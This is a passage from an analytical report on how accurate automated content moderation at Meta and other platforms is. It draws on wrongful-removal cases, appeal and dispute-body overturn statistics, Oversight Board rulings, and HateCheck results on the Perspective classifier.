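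By June, language models had taken over about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to have them handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The figures come from a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A second summary, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the first half of the replacement to 2025, so the speed of the change is unclear.

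In Meta's tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 per cent more violations. These are relative improvements, so if reviewers were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7 per cent. The models could also perform worse in particular languages or on particular topics, which the averages would not show. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few metrics to judge the models. Meta rejects the criticism.

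Later results are broadly consistent with Meta's claims. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, sampled precision improved on Instagram and barely changed on Facebook. Over the first half of 2026, the prevalence of forbidden nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had also begun using AI to measure prevalence, and part of the fall could be a measurement error if the models used for measurement and enforcement miss the same posts.

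Appeals do not currently allow an independent check, because Meta publishes appealed and restored content for each policy without separating the decisions of language models from those of people. Even with that split, a 13 per cent improvement would be hard to detect. If the error rate fell from 10 to 8.7 per cent and appeal behaviour stayed the same, an overturn rate of 36 per cent would fall to about 33. A 17 per cent rise in w/r, which a redesigned notice could cause, would cancel that difference. Posts that the models hide without notifying the owner would produce no appeals.

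Appeals may also not be an independent check on the models. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online, and it uses both people and technology to process new appeals. A model that decides appeals would probably repeat the mistakes of a similar model that removed the posts, which would lower the overturn rate and make Meta's moderation look more accurate.

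In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and to allow independent assessment. They nevertheless welcome the potential for fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data.

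Meta's phased rollout would allow a better comparison if the company published the date on which each policy and language switched to the new models. Outsiders could then compare overturn rates for the policies and languages that had switched with rates for those that had not. Events that affected both groups equally, such as a new appeal form, would largely cancel out. People would have to decide the appeals in both groups without knowing whether a model or a person had made the original decision.

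## Individual wrongful removals and bans traced from error to correction

Totals and trends rarely show why a platform removed a particular post. Published rulings and news reports give more detail on a few wrongful removals and bans, including what the user posted, which system acted, how the appeal went and who finally got the decision changed. Many of these cases became public because the appeal failed. Users can go to the Oversight Board only after exhausting Meta's own process, and people often contact journalists when nothing else has worked. The cases can therefore illustrate how corrections fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

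### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It resembled the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, above words that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta's software removed it 16 months later. By then it had three views and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

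A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a matching bank for criminal organisations, and the software matched the post to that image without making any prediction about it. Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the two-reviewer rule was not applied.

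The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rules on dangerous organisations to its rules on violence and incitement. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, or 98 per cent. Since the cartoon broke no rule, the five failed appeals suggest that reviewers reject about 2.3 per cent of valid appeals. The rate is probably higher for posts that are harder to judge.

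Each successful appeal restored one copy, while the bank entry kept triggering the removal of others. Meta's system for spotting banked items with many successful appeals alerted engineers around the time of this removal. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the user's post, reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the penalties that went with them.

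An overturn rate of 98 per cent is much stronger evidence of error here than it would be for a classifier, because the copies were identical. Reversing one removal was good evidence that the others were mistakes too, including those that nobody appealed. The total number of removals would show how many users did not appeal, but Meta barred the Board from publishing it because the company was concerned that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

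This was not misgeneralization. The software correctly recognised the image and repeated a human mistake.

### Breast cancer posts in 2020 and 2024

In the Brazilian breast cancer case described earlier, by contrast, a nudity classifier made its own prediction about a new picture, and misgeneralization is a likely cause of the error.

That user also appealed, but possibly nobody read the appeal, because the company was short of reviewers during the pandemic. The company restored the picture in early December, after the Board selected the case but too late for the October awareness campaign, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The company then asked the Board to drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed, and argued that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had made the decision. The distinction matters for preventing similar errors,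 since a classifier is likely to repeat its mistake on similar pictures until someone changes it.

The Board heard the case anyway, and this time Meta changed its software. Besides improving text detection, Meta promised to sample more training data, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. It also built a new classifier for health content. The earlier figure of 2,500 posts diverted to human reviewers covered 30 days ending in late March 2023. For 21 March to 18 April, Meta reported only 1,000. Either the effect varied a lot from month to month or Meta counted it differently.

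Meta made similar mistakes in October and November 2024. It removed 15 breast cancer awareness posts by users in 11 countries and restored them only after the Board pointed them out, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). Six posts had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had pictures with captions about people's experience of the disease. Nine of the 15 were on Instagram, where Meta had made its improvements in 2021.

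The mistakes may have occurred because the improved software recognised some kinds of medical context but not others. A drawing or a tattooed scar looks quite different from the photographs in the Brazilian post. But the Board did not establish whether software or people had removed the 15 posts. The posts also date from the quarter in which Meta's nudity removals roughly doubled, so a lower removal threshold could have caught them even if the classifier was no worse than before. The 15 mistakes also do not show whether the error rate had fallen since 2021, because nobody outside Meta knows how many similar posts it handled correctly.

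The Board had also asked Meta to guarantee human review when users appeal automated nudity removals. Meta declined, saying that reviewers already handle these appeals except when it lacks capacity. The Board thinks the 15 cases show that such a guarantee could improve accuracy. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) acknowledged the errors and announced no further changes.

### Account bans in 2025 and 2026

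Bans are harder to trace than removals because the notice often doesn't identify a post. The cause may be one picture, a pattern of behaviour or something a hacker did with a stolen password.

Some of the 2025 bans look like the result of a bug, which would explain a sudden wave of bans across unrelated groups better than misgeneralization would. TechRound reports that Meta admitted that June to wrongly removing Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025), attributes a wave of group and account bans to a malfunction in the moderation software.

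Misgeneralization is more plausible in the case of a children's gym in Santa Barbara, whose owner lost the gym's Facebook and Instagram pages and his personal account. Meta had announced the removal of 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour, and the owner believes his were removed in the same campaign. A gym has innocent reasons to post many pictures of other people's children. If most accounts that posted such pictures in a classifier's training data belonged to predators, the classifier could easily learn to treat the pictures themselves as a sign of predation. Meta has not disclosed what triggered the ban, so this explanation is a guess.

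Human review did not always correct a wrongful ban. In a case that the BBC reported and Slashdot summarised, a moderator double-checked a man's Instagram ban in June 2025 and upheld it. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram. Restoring the Instagram account may have left in place whatever had triggered the first ban.

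The *New York Times* investigated a further group of bans in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, teach English online to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta marked their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Notebookcheck adds that Meta never told them which post was the problem. After the newspaper raised the case, Meta restored the accounts and apologised.

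A fraud classifier might mistake a legitimate business selling lessons for a scam that uses similar language, but without the post or the score, there is no way to tell whether that happened to the Hansons.

The newspaper had asked Meta about five accounts. Meta said it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the investigation. Hackers had taken over the other two. Meta maintains that those two bans were correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules, but it returned the accounts to their owners.

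One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned the group's head, Athenia Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. The software may have classified the content correctly and erred only in attributing it to her, so her reinstatement is poor evidence of a classifier error.

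Meta also replied that its older moderation tools had made all five bans. If so, the cases reveal little about how accurately the language models Meta adopted in 2026 decide whom to ban. But the use of older tools does not explain why the appeals failed. In the Hansons' case, either a reviewer repeated the software's mistake or Meta did not keep its promise that people decide account appeals.

Meta banned the influencer Roberto Suarez, who had over 500,000 followers, and later restored his account. It soon banned him again for alleged copyright violations, which he denies, and reinstated him after a newspaper asked about the ban. The second ban cited a different kind of violation from the first, so it may have been an unrelated mistake.

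Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". A person could hardly have reviewed two decades of posts in that time, so the rejection was probably automated. Meta did not directly answer The Canadian Press's questions and pointed to a post about its support tools.

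Nobody outside Meta can tell whether Ault's ban was a mistake. If it was, the appeal record would not show the error, because her failed appeal would look the same as one from someone who deserved a ban. Some users may not be able to appeal at all. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often find appeals "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

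### The No Kings suspension

No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, its Instagram account went offline for about 90 minutes. The coalition regained full access at 5:33 p.m., about four hours after the suspension began.

Meta gave two different explanations. That evening, its spokesman Andy Stone blamed automated systems that react when an account posts, shares or comments very often. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, 2026). The next day, Stone said that security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, which resembled malicious bot traffic. About an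 hour after the suspension, an automated review found that it was a mistake, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

According to Meta's second explanation, the trigger was the account's network traffic, and no classifier had misread a post. Whether this counts as misgeneralization depends on how the security system works. If engineers had set a fixed limit on how fast an account may read pages, the limit was too crude. But if a model had learned from past traffic to recognise malicious bots, a campaign group using an AI agent could fall outside the model's training data. Meta has not disclosed which kind of system it used. The mistake is likely to recur as more organisations use agents to run their accounts.

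Meta's first explanation would have led anyone investigating the error to the wrong system. The quick correction also seems to have come from Meta's own automated check rather than an appeal. If so, the complaint figures would not include it.

Meta has said less about the cause of its mistakes in Brazil. During the presidential election in October, President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors told the electoral court that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

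Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta told the court a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The Hansons waited a week for a rejection. Prominent users are more likely to make the news and may also get their accounts back sooner, so published cases could make corrections look faster than they usually are.

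### How a reversal can correct the system

Matching banks are the easiest systems to correct because a single deletion stops all future removals based on that entry. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes how reversals can lead to such a deletion. Automated alerts detect a spike in appeals, and staff review the item and take it out of the bank. They can also move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. That protection could cause missed violations if someone reposts a harmless image with a caption that breaks the rules.

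Some teams at Meta also use an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. If it were set to trip when at least eight of the first ten appeals succeeded, the cartoon's 98 per cent success rate would almost certainly have tripped it after ten appeals, and the image would not have stayed in the bank through 215 appeals. However, a rarely posted image might never attract ten appeals.

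Meta said it would extend these tools gradually because no single team runs all its banks. For some established banks, staff pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. The Board also wanted Meta to publish how often it banks content by mistake under each policy. Meta refused, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. Without those figures, outsiders can't check how well the circuit breakers work.

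Restoring posts in bulk is straightforward when the platform has recorded something they share, such as the same bank entry or faulty software release. A classifier's mistakes usually have no such link, so engineers have to search for similar posts or run old removals through a corrected classifier. Bulk restoration repairs past mistakes, but someone still has to fix the cause to prevent new ones.

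A platform can also change the threshold for removal. This works well if most of the reversed decisions had scores just above it, but badly against misgeneralization, because the classifier may give high scores to posts it gets wrong. Suppose software removes anything that scores above 90 per cent for nudity, and harmless medical pictures score 97. To spare them, the platform would have to raise the threshold above 97, and it would then no longer automatically remove any of the pornography that scores between 90 and 97. Meta's 2021 change avoided this problem by detecting signs of a medical context and sending posts that had them to reviewers.

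Retraining can change the rule a classifier has learned, but appeals are a risky source of training data. Suppose software removes 10,000 medical pictures, 9,000 of which the platform's rules allow. If 2 per cent of the wronged users appeal and all of them win, the platform gets 180 corrected labels. If it assumes that every other removal was right, it will train the next classifier on 180 pictures labelled as allowed and 9,820 labelled as forbidden, which could strengthen the mistaken rule.

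Training only on decided appeals avoids those false labels, but it favours groups that appeal often. Suppose the classifier wrongly removes 10,000 posts in English and 10,000 in Burmese. If users appeal 10 per cent of the English removals and 0.1 per cent of the Burmese ones, and every appeal succeeds, the platform gets 1,000 corrected examples in English and 10 in Burmese. The retrained classifier may improve only in English. Successful appeals would still fall sharply, because nearly all of them came from English speakers, and the platform could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

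A correct reversal can also be a misleading training label. If Meta had recorded the reinstatement of JuneteenthNY as proof that the account's content was acceptable, it could have trained a child safety classifier to permit what the hackers posted. Reviewers therefore need to record why they reversed a decision, and engineers should exclude from training data any reversals made for reasons unrelated to the content.

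In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to keep checking a representative sample of automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them. This would provide labels that do not depend on appeals. In 2025, the Board concluded that Meta had never addressed the proposal, because the company had merged it into its response on text detection. However, such a sample would contain few posts in small languages or on rare topics, so a platform would have to sample those posts more heavily to correct misgeneralization there.

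## What independent review bodies find when they re-decide cases

Platforms judge their own work both when they handle appeals and when they label samples to estimate precision. Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's blind spots, so they may find errors that both methods miss. Most published outside rulings come from Meta's Oversight Board and the out-of-court dispute bodies that national regulators certify under the DSA.

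### How a dispute reaches an outside body

Regulators in eight EU countries have certified nine dispute bodies, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The procedure described here comes from its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026.

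A user fills in a free online form. Staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's scope, which excludes hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material. They then ask the platform for the content or, if the dispute is over a suspended account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the user wants a post taken down and the platform doesn't send a copy, the Centre can open the link and look at the post.

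Reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions to them. The Centre sends its ruling to the user and the platform, which does not have to carry it out. Decisions took 65 days on average.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without seeing the content, which is called a default decision. Because default decisions result from the platform's failure to cooperate, they are not evidence that the original decision was wrong.

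### How default decisions change the overturn rate

In those 12 months, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope. It made 10,285 decisions. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times. The other 7,378 were default decisions against the platform. Platforms lost 59 per cent of the cases in which the Centre reviewed the content, but 88 per cent of all the cases it decided.

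The next table separates the three main types of dispute. The default count for suspensions is the total minus the counts for the other two types, and the last column is an approximate calculation.

| Type of dispute | Default decisions | Reviewed cases | Overturned after review | Overturned, including defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | about 1,200 | about 590 | 52% | 84% |
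| Platform left content up | about 1,100 | about 2,160 | 63% | 75% |
| Platform suspended an account | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | 98% |

Suspensions have the lowest overturn rate among reviewed cases, but the highest once default decisions are included, because platforms hardly ever supplied the content. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the post, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. They may also have based some suspensions on a pattern of behaviour, in which case there may have been no final offending post to send.

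The 35 per cent figure is therefore a weak guide to the other 5,000 suspensions. If platforms mostly sent content when it clearly broke the rules, the true share of mistaken bans among these disputes would be higher. If they sent whatever was easiest to find, it could be higher or lower. Across all types of dispute, platforms could have been wrong in 17 to 88 per cent of the decided cases, depending on how the Centre would have ruled on the content it never saw.

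Even a complete set of reviews would not give an error rate for the platforms, because users choose which decisions to dispute. The Centre had 12,400 eligible disputes, while TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube received about 38 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025 alone. People who go to an outside body may have stronger cases than most, or they may just be angrier.

The samples are also too small to rank the platforms on removals. The Centre overturned 55 per cent of Facebook's removals, 49 per cent of TikTok's and 47 per cent of Instagram's. TikTok's figure is based on only 83 reviewed cases, so it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Chance could also explain the gap between Facebook and Instagram.

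### Errors in both directions

A dispute body hears from users who want a post restored and from users who want one removed. Its results can therefore show, for the same policy, how often it disagreed with platforms' decisions to remove posts and how often it disagreed with their decisions to leave posts up.

| Policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
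| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |

For restricted goods, which include drugs, all the mistakes in these disputes were wrongful removals. A removal threshold that is too low would produce this result, as would a classifier that treats any mention of a drug as an attempt to sell it. In one case from Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report*, which covers November 2024 to August 2025, Facebook had suspended a group in Cyprus under its restricted goods policy. The Centre found that the policy's exception for discussing the medical merits of prescription drugs applied, and Facebook restored the group.

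Fraud looks different, since the Centre overturned most of the disputed removals and most of the disputed decisions to leave content up. Changing a threshold can't fix both kinds of error, because a higher one would let through more scams and a lower one would remove more honest offers. More likely, the platforms' systems or reviewers can't reliably tell scams from honest offers. The samples are small, though, and people may dispute only the most obvious mistakes of either kind.

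Some of the wrongful removals resemble the breast cancer cases. In March 2025, a user in Poland disputed Facebook's removal of a picture of a man examining himself for testicular cancer. Meta's rules allow nudity in pictures of self-examination, and the Centre recommended restoring the post with a warning screen. Meta also removed a Czech photographer's nude photograph even though both nipples were blurred, as its rules require. Either a nudity classifier that ignored the exception or the blurring, or a hurried reviewer, could have made these mistakes.

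### What other certified bodies found

Dispute bodies as a group overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). They reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which Agence Europe dates to the first half of 2025. The overturn rate is lower than the Centre's 59 per cent, but the two may not be comparable because Pingen does not separate default decisions from reviewed cases.

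User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, ruled against platforms more often. It received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found 84.4 per cent of the platforms' decisions unjustified in the proceedings it concluded, and 72.1 per cent in those where it carried out a substantive legal review. These figures come from Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights.

Missing content was also a problem for User Rights. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66 per cent of cases without that material, nearly always in the user's favour.

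User Rights also sends platforms the user's explanation before review, and the case ends if the platform reverses its decision. This happened in 35.8 per cent of completed cases, but the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. These early reversals make overturn rates after review hard to compare. Suppose two platforms each face 100 disputes and are wrong in 60 of them. If the first reverses none of its decisions early, reviewers overturn 60 per cent of its cases. If the second reverses 40 obvious mistakes early, reviewers see only 60 cases and overturn 20, or 33 per cent.

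Austria's dispute body, part of the regulator RTR, received 1,004 applications in 2025. Of the 922 within its remit, 65.7 per cent concerned suspended or closed accounts, according to RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). RTR first tries to mediate and rules only if the two sides cannot agree.

Platforms sometimes told RTR that an action was correct but that they had given the user the wrong reason. A notice might cite spam, impersonation or privacy when the real ground was hate speech. Such an error would not appear as a reversal, since the post or account stays down, but it would distort any study that sorts removals by policy, because a hate speech decision could be counted as spam.

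### Missed violations in disputes over content left up

Unlike appeals against removals, disputes over content left up can reveal missed violations. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about 2,160 cases in which a platform refused to act on a user's report. It overturned 1,350 of those refusals, judging each time that the platform had missed a violation of its own rules.

Most cases in which a post was wrongly left up involve at least two failures. The platform's software did not remove the post when it was published, and after the post was reported, a reviewer who could easily have been a person decided to leave it up.

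Campaign groups strongly influence these figures. Three organisations that work against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent of them, compared with about 58 per cent for everyone else. Hate speech accounts for two thirds of all the reviewed refusals. The Centre overturned just under half of the refusals made under other policies.

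Groups like these choose cases deliberately, often to document a problem. The NGO HateAid (2025), for instance, tested users' rights on five large platforms by reporting 301 pieces of illegal content. It made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four dispute bodies. Such tests can show that a type of failure exists, but the overturn rate depends on which posts the testers selected.

In the cases it reviewed, the Centre overturned 74 per cent of Instagram's decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, compared with 61 per cent of Facebook's. With 565 and 385 cases respectively, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Yet Meta applies the same policies to both services, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Instagram may handle hate speech less well, perhaps because its posts and comments look different, or campaigners may have found more blatant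 examples there.

The disputes from digiQ, a Slovak organisation, are the most suggestive of misgeneralization. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84 per cent of the cases it reviewed, compared with 64 per cent for a Polish group, the 'NEVER AGAIN' Association. Most of digiQ's cases concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had not assessed at all. Slovak has far fewer speakers than Polish, so classifiers probably had fewer examples to learn from. But the Centre's figures combine filter errors with cases where the platform never assessed the post, which is a different kind of failure. digiQ may also have picked clearer cases than the Polish group.

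New formats could cause similar misses. In March 2026, the non-profit International Media Support disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to give a newsreader a false script about Russian missiles and matching lip movements. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. A classifier trained on older kinds of misinformation might well fail to flag a familiar newsreader in a real studio, although TikTok also left the video up after someone reported it.

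These misses are too few to set a useful upper limit on recall. The Centre found 876 missed violations on Facebook and Instagram, which together made 228 million moderation decisions on their own initiative in the EU in half a year. If all of those decisions had been correct removals, the 876 misses would lower the maximum possible recall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The method could work better for a narrow category of posts. If a platform had correctly removed 1,000 Slovak hate speech posts and reviewers had confirmed that it missed 300 more, its recall could be no higher than 77 per cent. Platforms do not publish how many such posts they correctly remove.

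Another difficulty is that platforms often disagree with the rulings. A platform admits an error when it reverses a decision after a user's report, but a dispute body's ruling is only an outside opinion. Platforms rejected or did not answer most of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings in the three groups' cases. Some rulings also depend on judgement. A user in France reported a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation, but the Centre recommended removal, relying on the stated purpose of Meta's hate speech policy and the company's general principles. It would be a mistake to count that post as a classifier's miss, because Meta and the Centre disagreed about what the rule means.

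### How the Oversight Board selects cases

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. A committee shortlists cases and then selects the ones to hear. It prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A common mistake about an ordinary post is unlikely to be selected unless it illustrates a broader issue.

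Meta often reverses its original decision when the Oversight Board selects a case. It did so in 31 of the 65 decisions in 2024, and the Board issued a short summary decision in each. In a recent example from the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta had originally left up an Instagram comment that mocked someone for using a wheelchair.

Earlier figures show the same thing at the shortlist stage. In its first period of work, from October 2020 to the end of 2021, the Board shortlisted 130 cases, and Meta decided that it had been wrong in 51 of them, or 39 per cent. The Board called this a "high error rate", according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body*. In 2022, Meta found that it had been wrong in 32 of 50 cases under consideration, or 64 per cent, Gizmodo reported. The rise may reflect the Board getting better at choosing doubtful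 decisions rather than worse moderation.

These figures are more useful as evidence about Meta's appeals process than about its overall error rate, which they do not estimate. Users can normally appeal to the Board only after Meta has had a chance to reconsider, so Meta had already upheld many of these decisions on internal appeal. In Meta's own statistics, those appeals would have counted as correctly rejected.

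Meta might have other reasons to reverse a decision at that point. It can bring in specialists who would never see an ordinary appeal and who may notice context that a reviewer missed. It may also prefer a quiet correction to a critical public ruling. In the Brazilian breast cancer case, Meta restored the post and then asked the Board not to hear the case.

### When the rule is the problem

Unlike Appeals Centre Europe, the Board can also criticise the rules themselves. In 2024, it examined Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", which roughly means "martyr". Meta assumed the word was always praise, so it removed posts that used it about anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board pointed out that people use the word in many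 ways, including some that express no approval.

People wrote this error into the policy, though it looks a lot like misgeneralization because a surface feature stood in for what Meta wanted to find. Software that removed every such post would have applied the rule correctly. An appeal reviewer would have upheld the removals, a precision audit would have counted them as correct, and a dispute body that applies the platform's rules would have had little basis for objecting.

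Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations. The Board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. Fewer removals could explain the increase, but events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word between the two periods.

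### The June 2026 decision on account bans

The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to suspend Donald Trump but criticised the suspension's indefinite length, the Law Society Gazette reported. The Board's first ruling on a permanent ban came later, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June. It upheld Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers.

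Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. When she first complained to people she knew at Meta, staff removed a different post, which called her a "whore", but left the two threats online. They identified the threats only after a second complaint. The Board was seriously concerned by the delay and noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

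The case is good evidence that violations were missed, but poor evidence of why. A bullseye drawn over a face may be hard to detect for software that recognises threats mainly from words. However, the first internal escalation also missed the threats, so better software might not have been enough.

The Board also invited public comments and received more than 750 that met its terms. Most came from people who said Meta had banned them by mistake or without a reason they understood. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said it had rejected their appeals within moments. These accounts are unverified, and people with a grievance had the most reason to write. But the complaints about child exploitation bans deserve attention because Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes over such material, so its figures would miss any such errors.

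The Board cannot take these complaints as appeals either. Meta referred the June case to the Board. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) lists the new review under "account appealability", but banned users still have no right to bring a case. Meta also referred the next ban case, which the Board announced in December 2026. As long as Meta supplies the cases, the Board may see mostly bans that the company is prepared to defend.

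Because the June case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations. One is that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and people to review difficult cases first, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban. It also wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable under each rule that carries such a ban, broken down by region and language. Those counts would help researchers find unusual clusters of bans, but researchers would also need to know how many bans the platform later reversed.

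### Whether software or a person made the decision

An overturned decision is evidence about a classifier only if a classifier made the decision. Eder and colleagues cite User Rights' overturn rates as a reason automated moderation needs outside correction, but those rates do not separate automated decisions from human ones. Appeals Centre Europe breaks down its results by platform, policy and type of dispute, but not by whether a person or an automated system made the original decision.

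RTR observed that platforms sometimes restricted content on harsh grounds without considering the context. It suspects that their algorithms react too strongly to certain signal words, which would be a typical case of misgeneralization. RTR cannot confirm this because it sees the outcome and the platform's explanation but not the system that produced them.

The Oversight Board is in a better position because it can question Meta, which is how it learned that a matching bank had removed the Colombian police cartoon. But it says it never gets as much access to Meta as it would like. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the account in the December 2026 case had a profile picture showing leaders of Romania's wartime fascist movement and a racial slur in its name. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer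 found that the picture broke the rules, so the case will reveal little about classifiers, whatever the Board decides.

Dispute bodies could collect some of this information without the platforms' help. They could ask users to attach the platform's statement of reasons, which must disclose any use of automated tools, and then publish separate overturn rates for decisions made with and without automation. The results would be rough, because some users say they never received a notice, and Facebook and Instagram have not labelled automated decisions reliably in the EU's public database.

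## What audit studies find that appeals miss

Dispute bodies see only the cases that people choose to bring, but in an audit study the researchers choose the cases. They collect or write posts, decide which ones are hateful, run them through a classifier and count its mistakes. This gives the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags and the share of hateful ones that it misses, neither of which appeals can reveal. Researchers can also change one feature at a time. If a classifier accepts a sentence about women but flags the same sentence about gay people, the name of the group made the difference. Most of these studies cover hate speech in English.

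### Functional tests of hate speech classifiers

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a method from software engineering that checks one behaviour of a program at a time. It contains 3,728 short test cases grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, such as threats, and the other 11 contain harmless statements with similar wording. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labelled each case, and the researchers kept only cases where at least four agreed with the intended label.

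In December 2020, the team tried the tests on Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity.

| Test | Correct answer | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expressions of hatred for a group | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it | Harmless | 18.4% |
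| Slurs that members of the target group have reclaimed | Harmless | 28.4% |
| Hate with extra spaces between letters | Hateful | 74.0% |
| Hate with digits in place of letters | Hateful | 68.2% |

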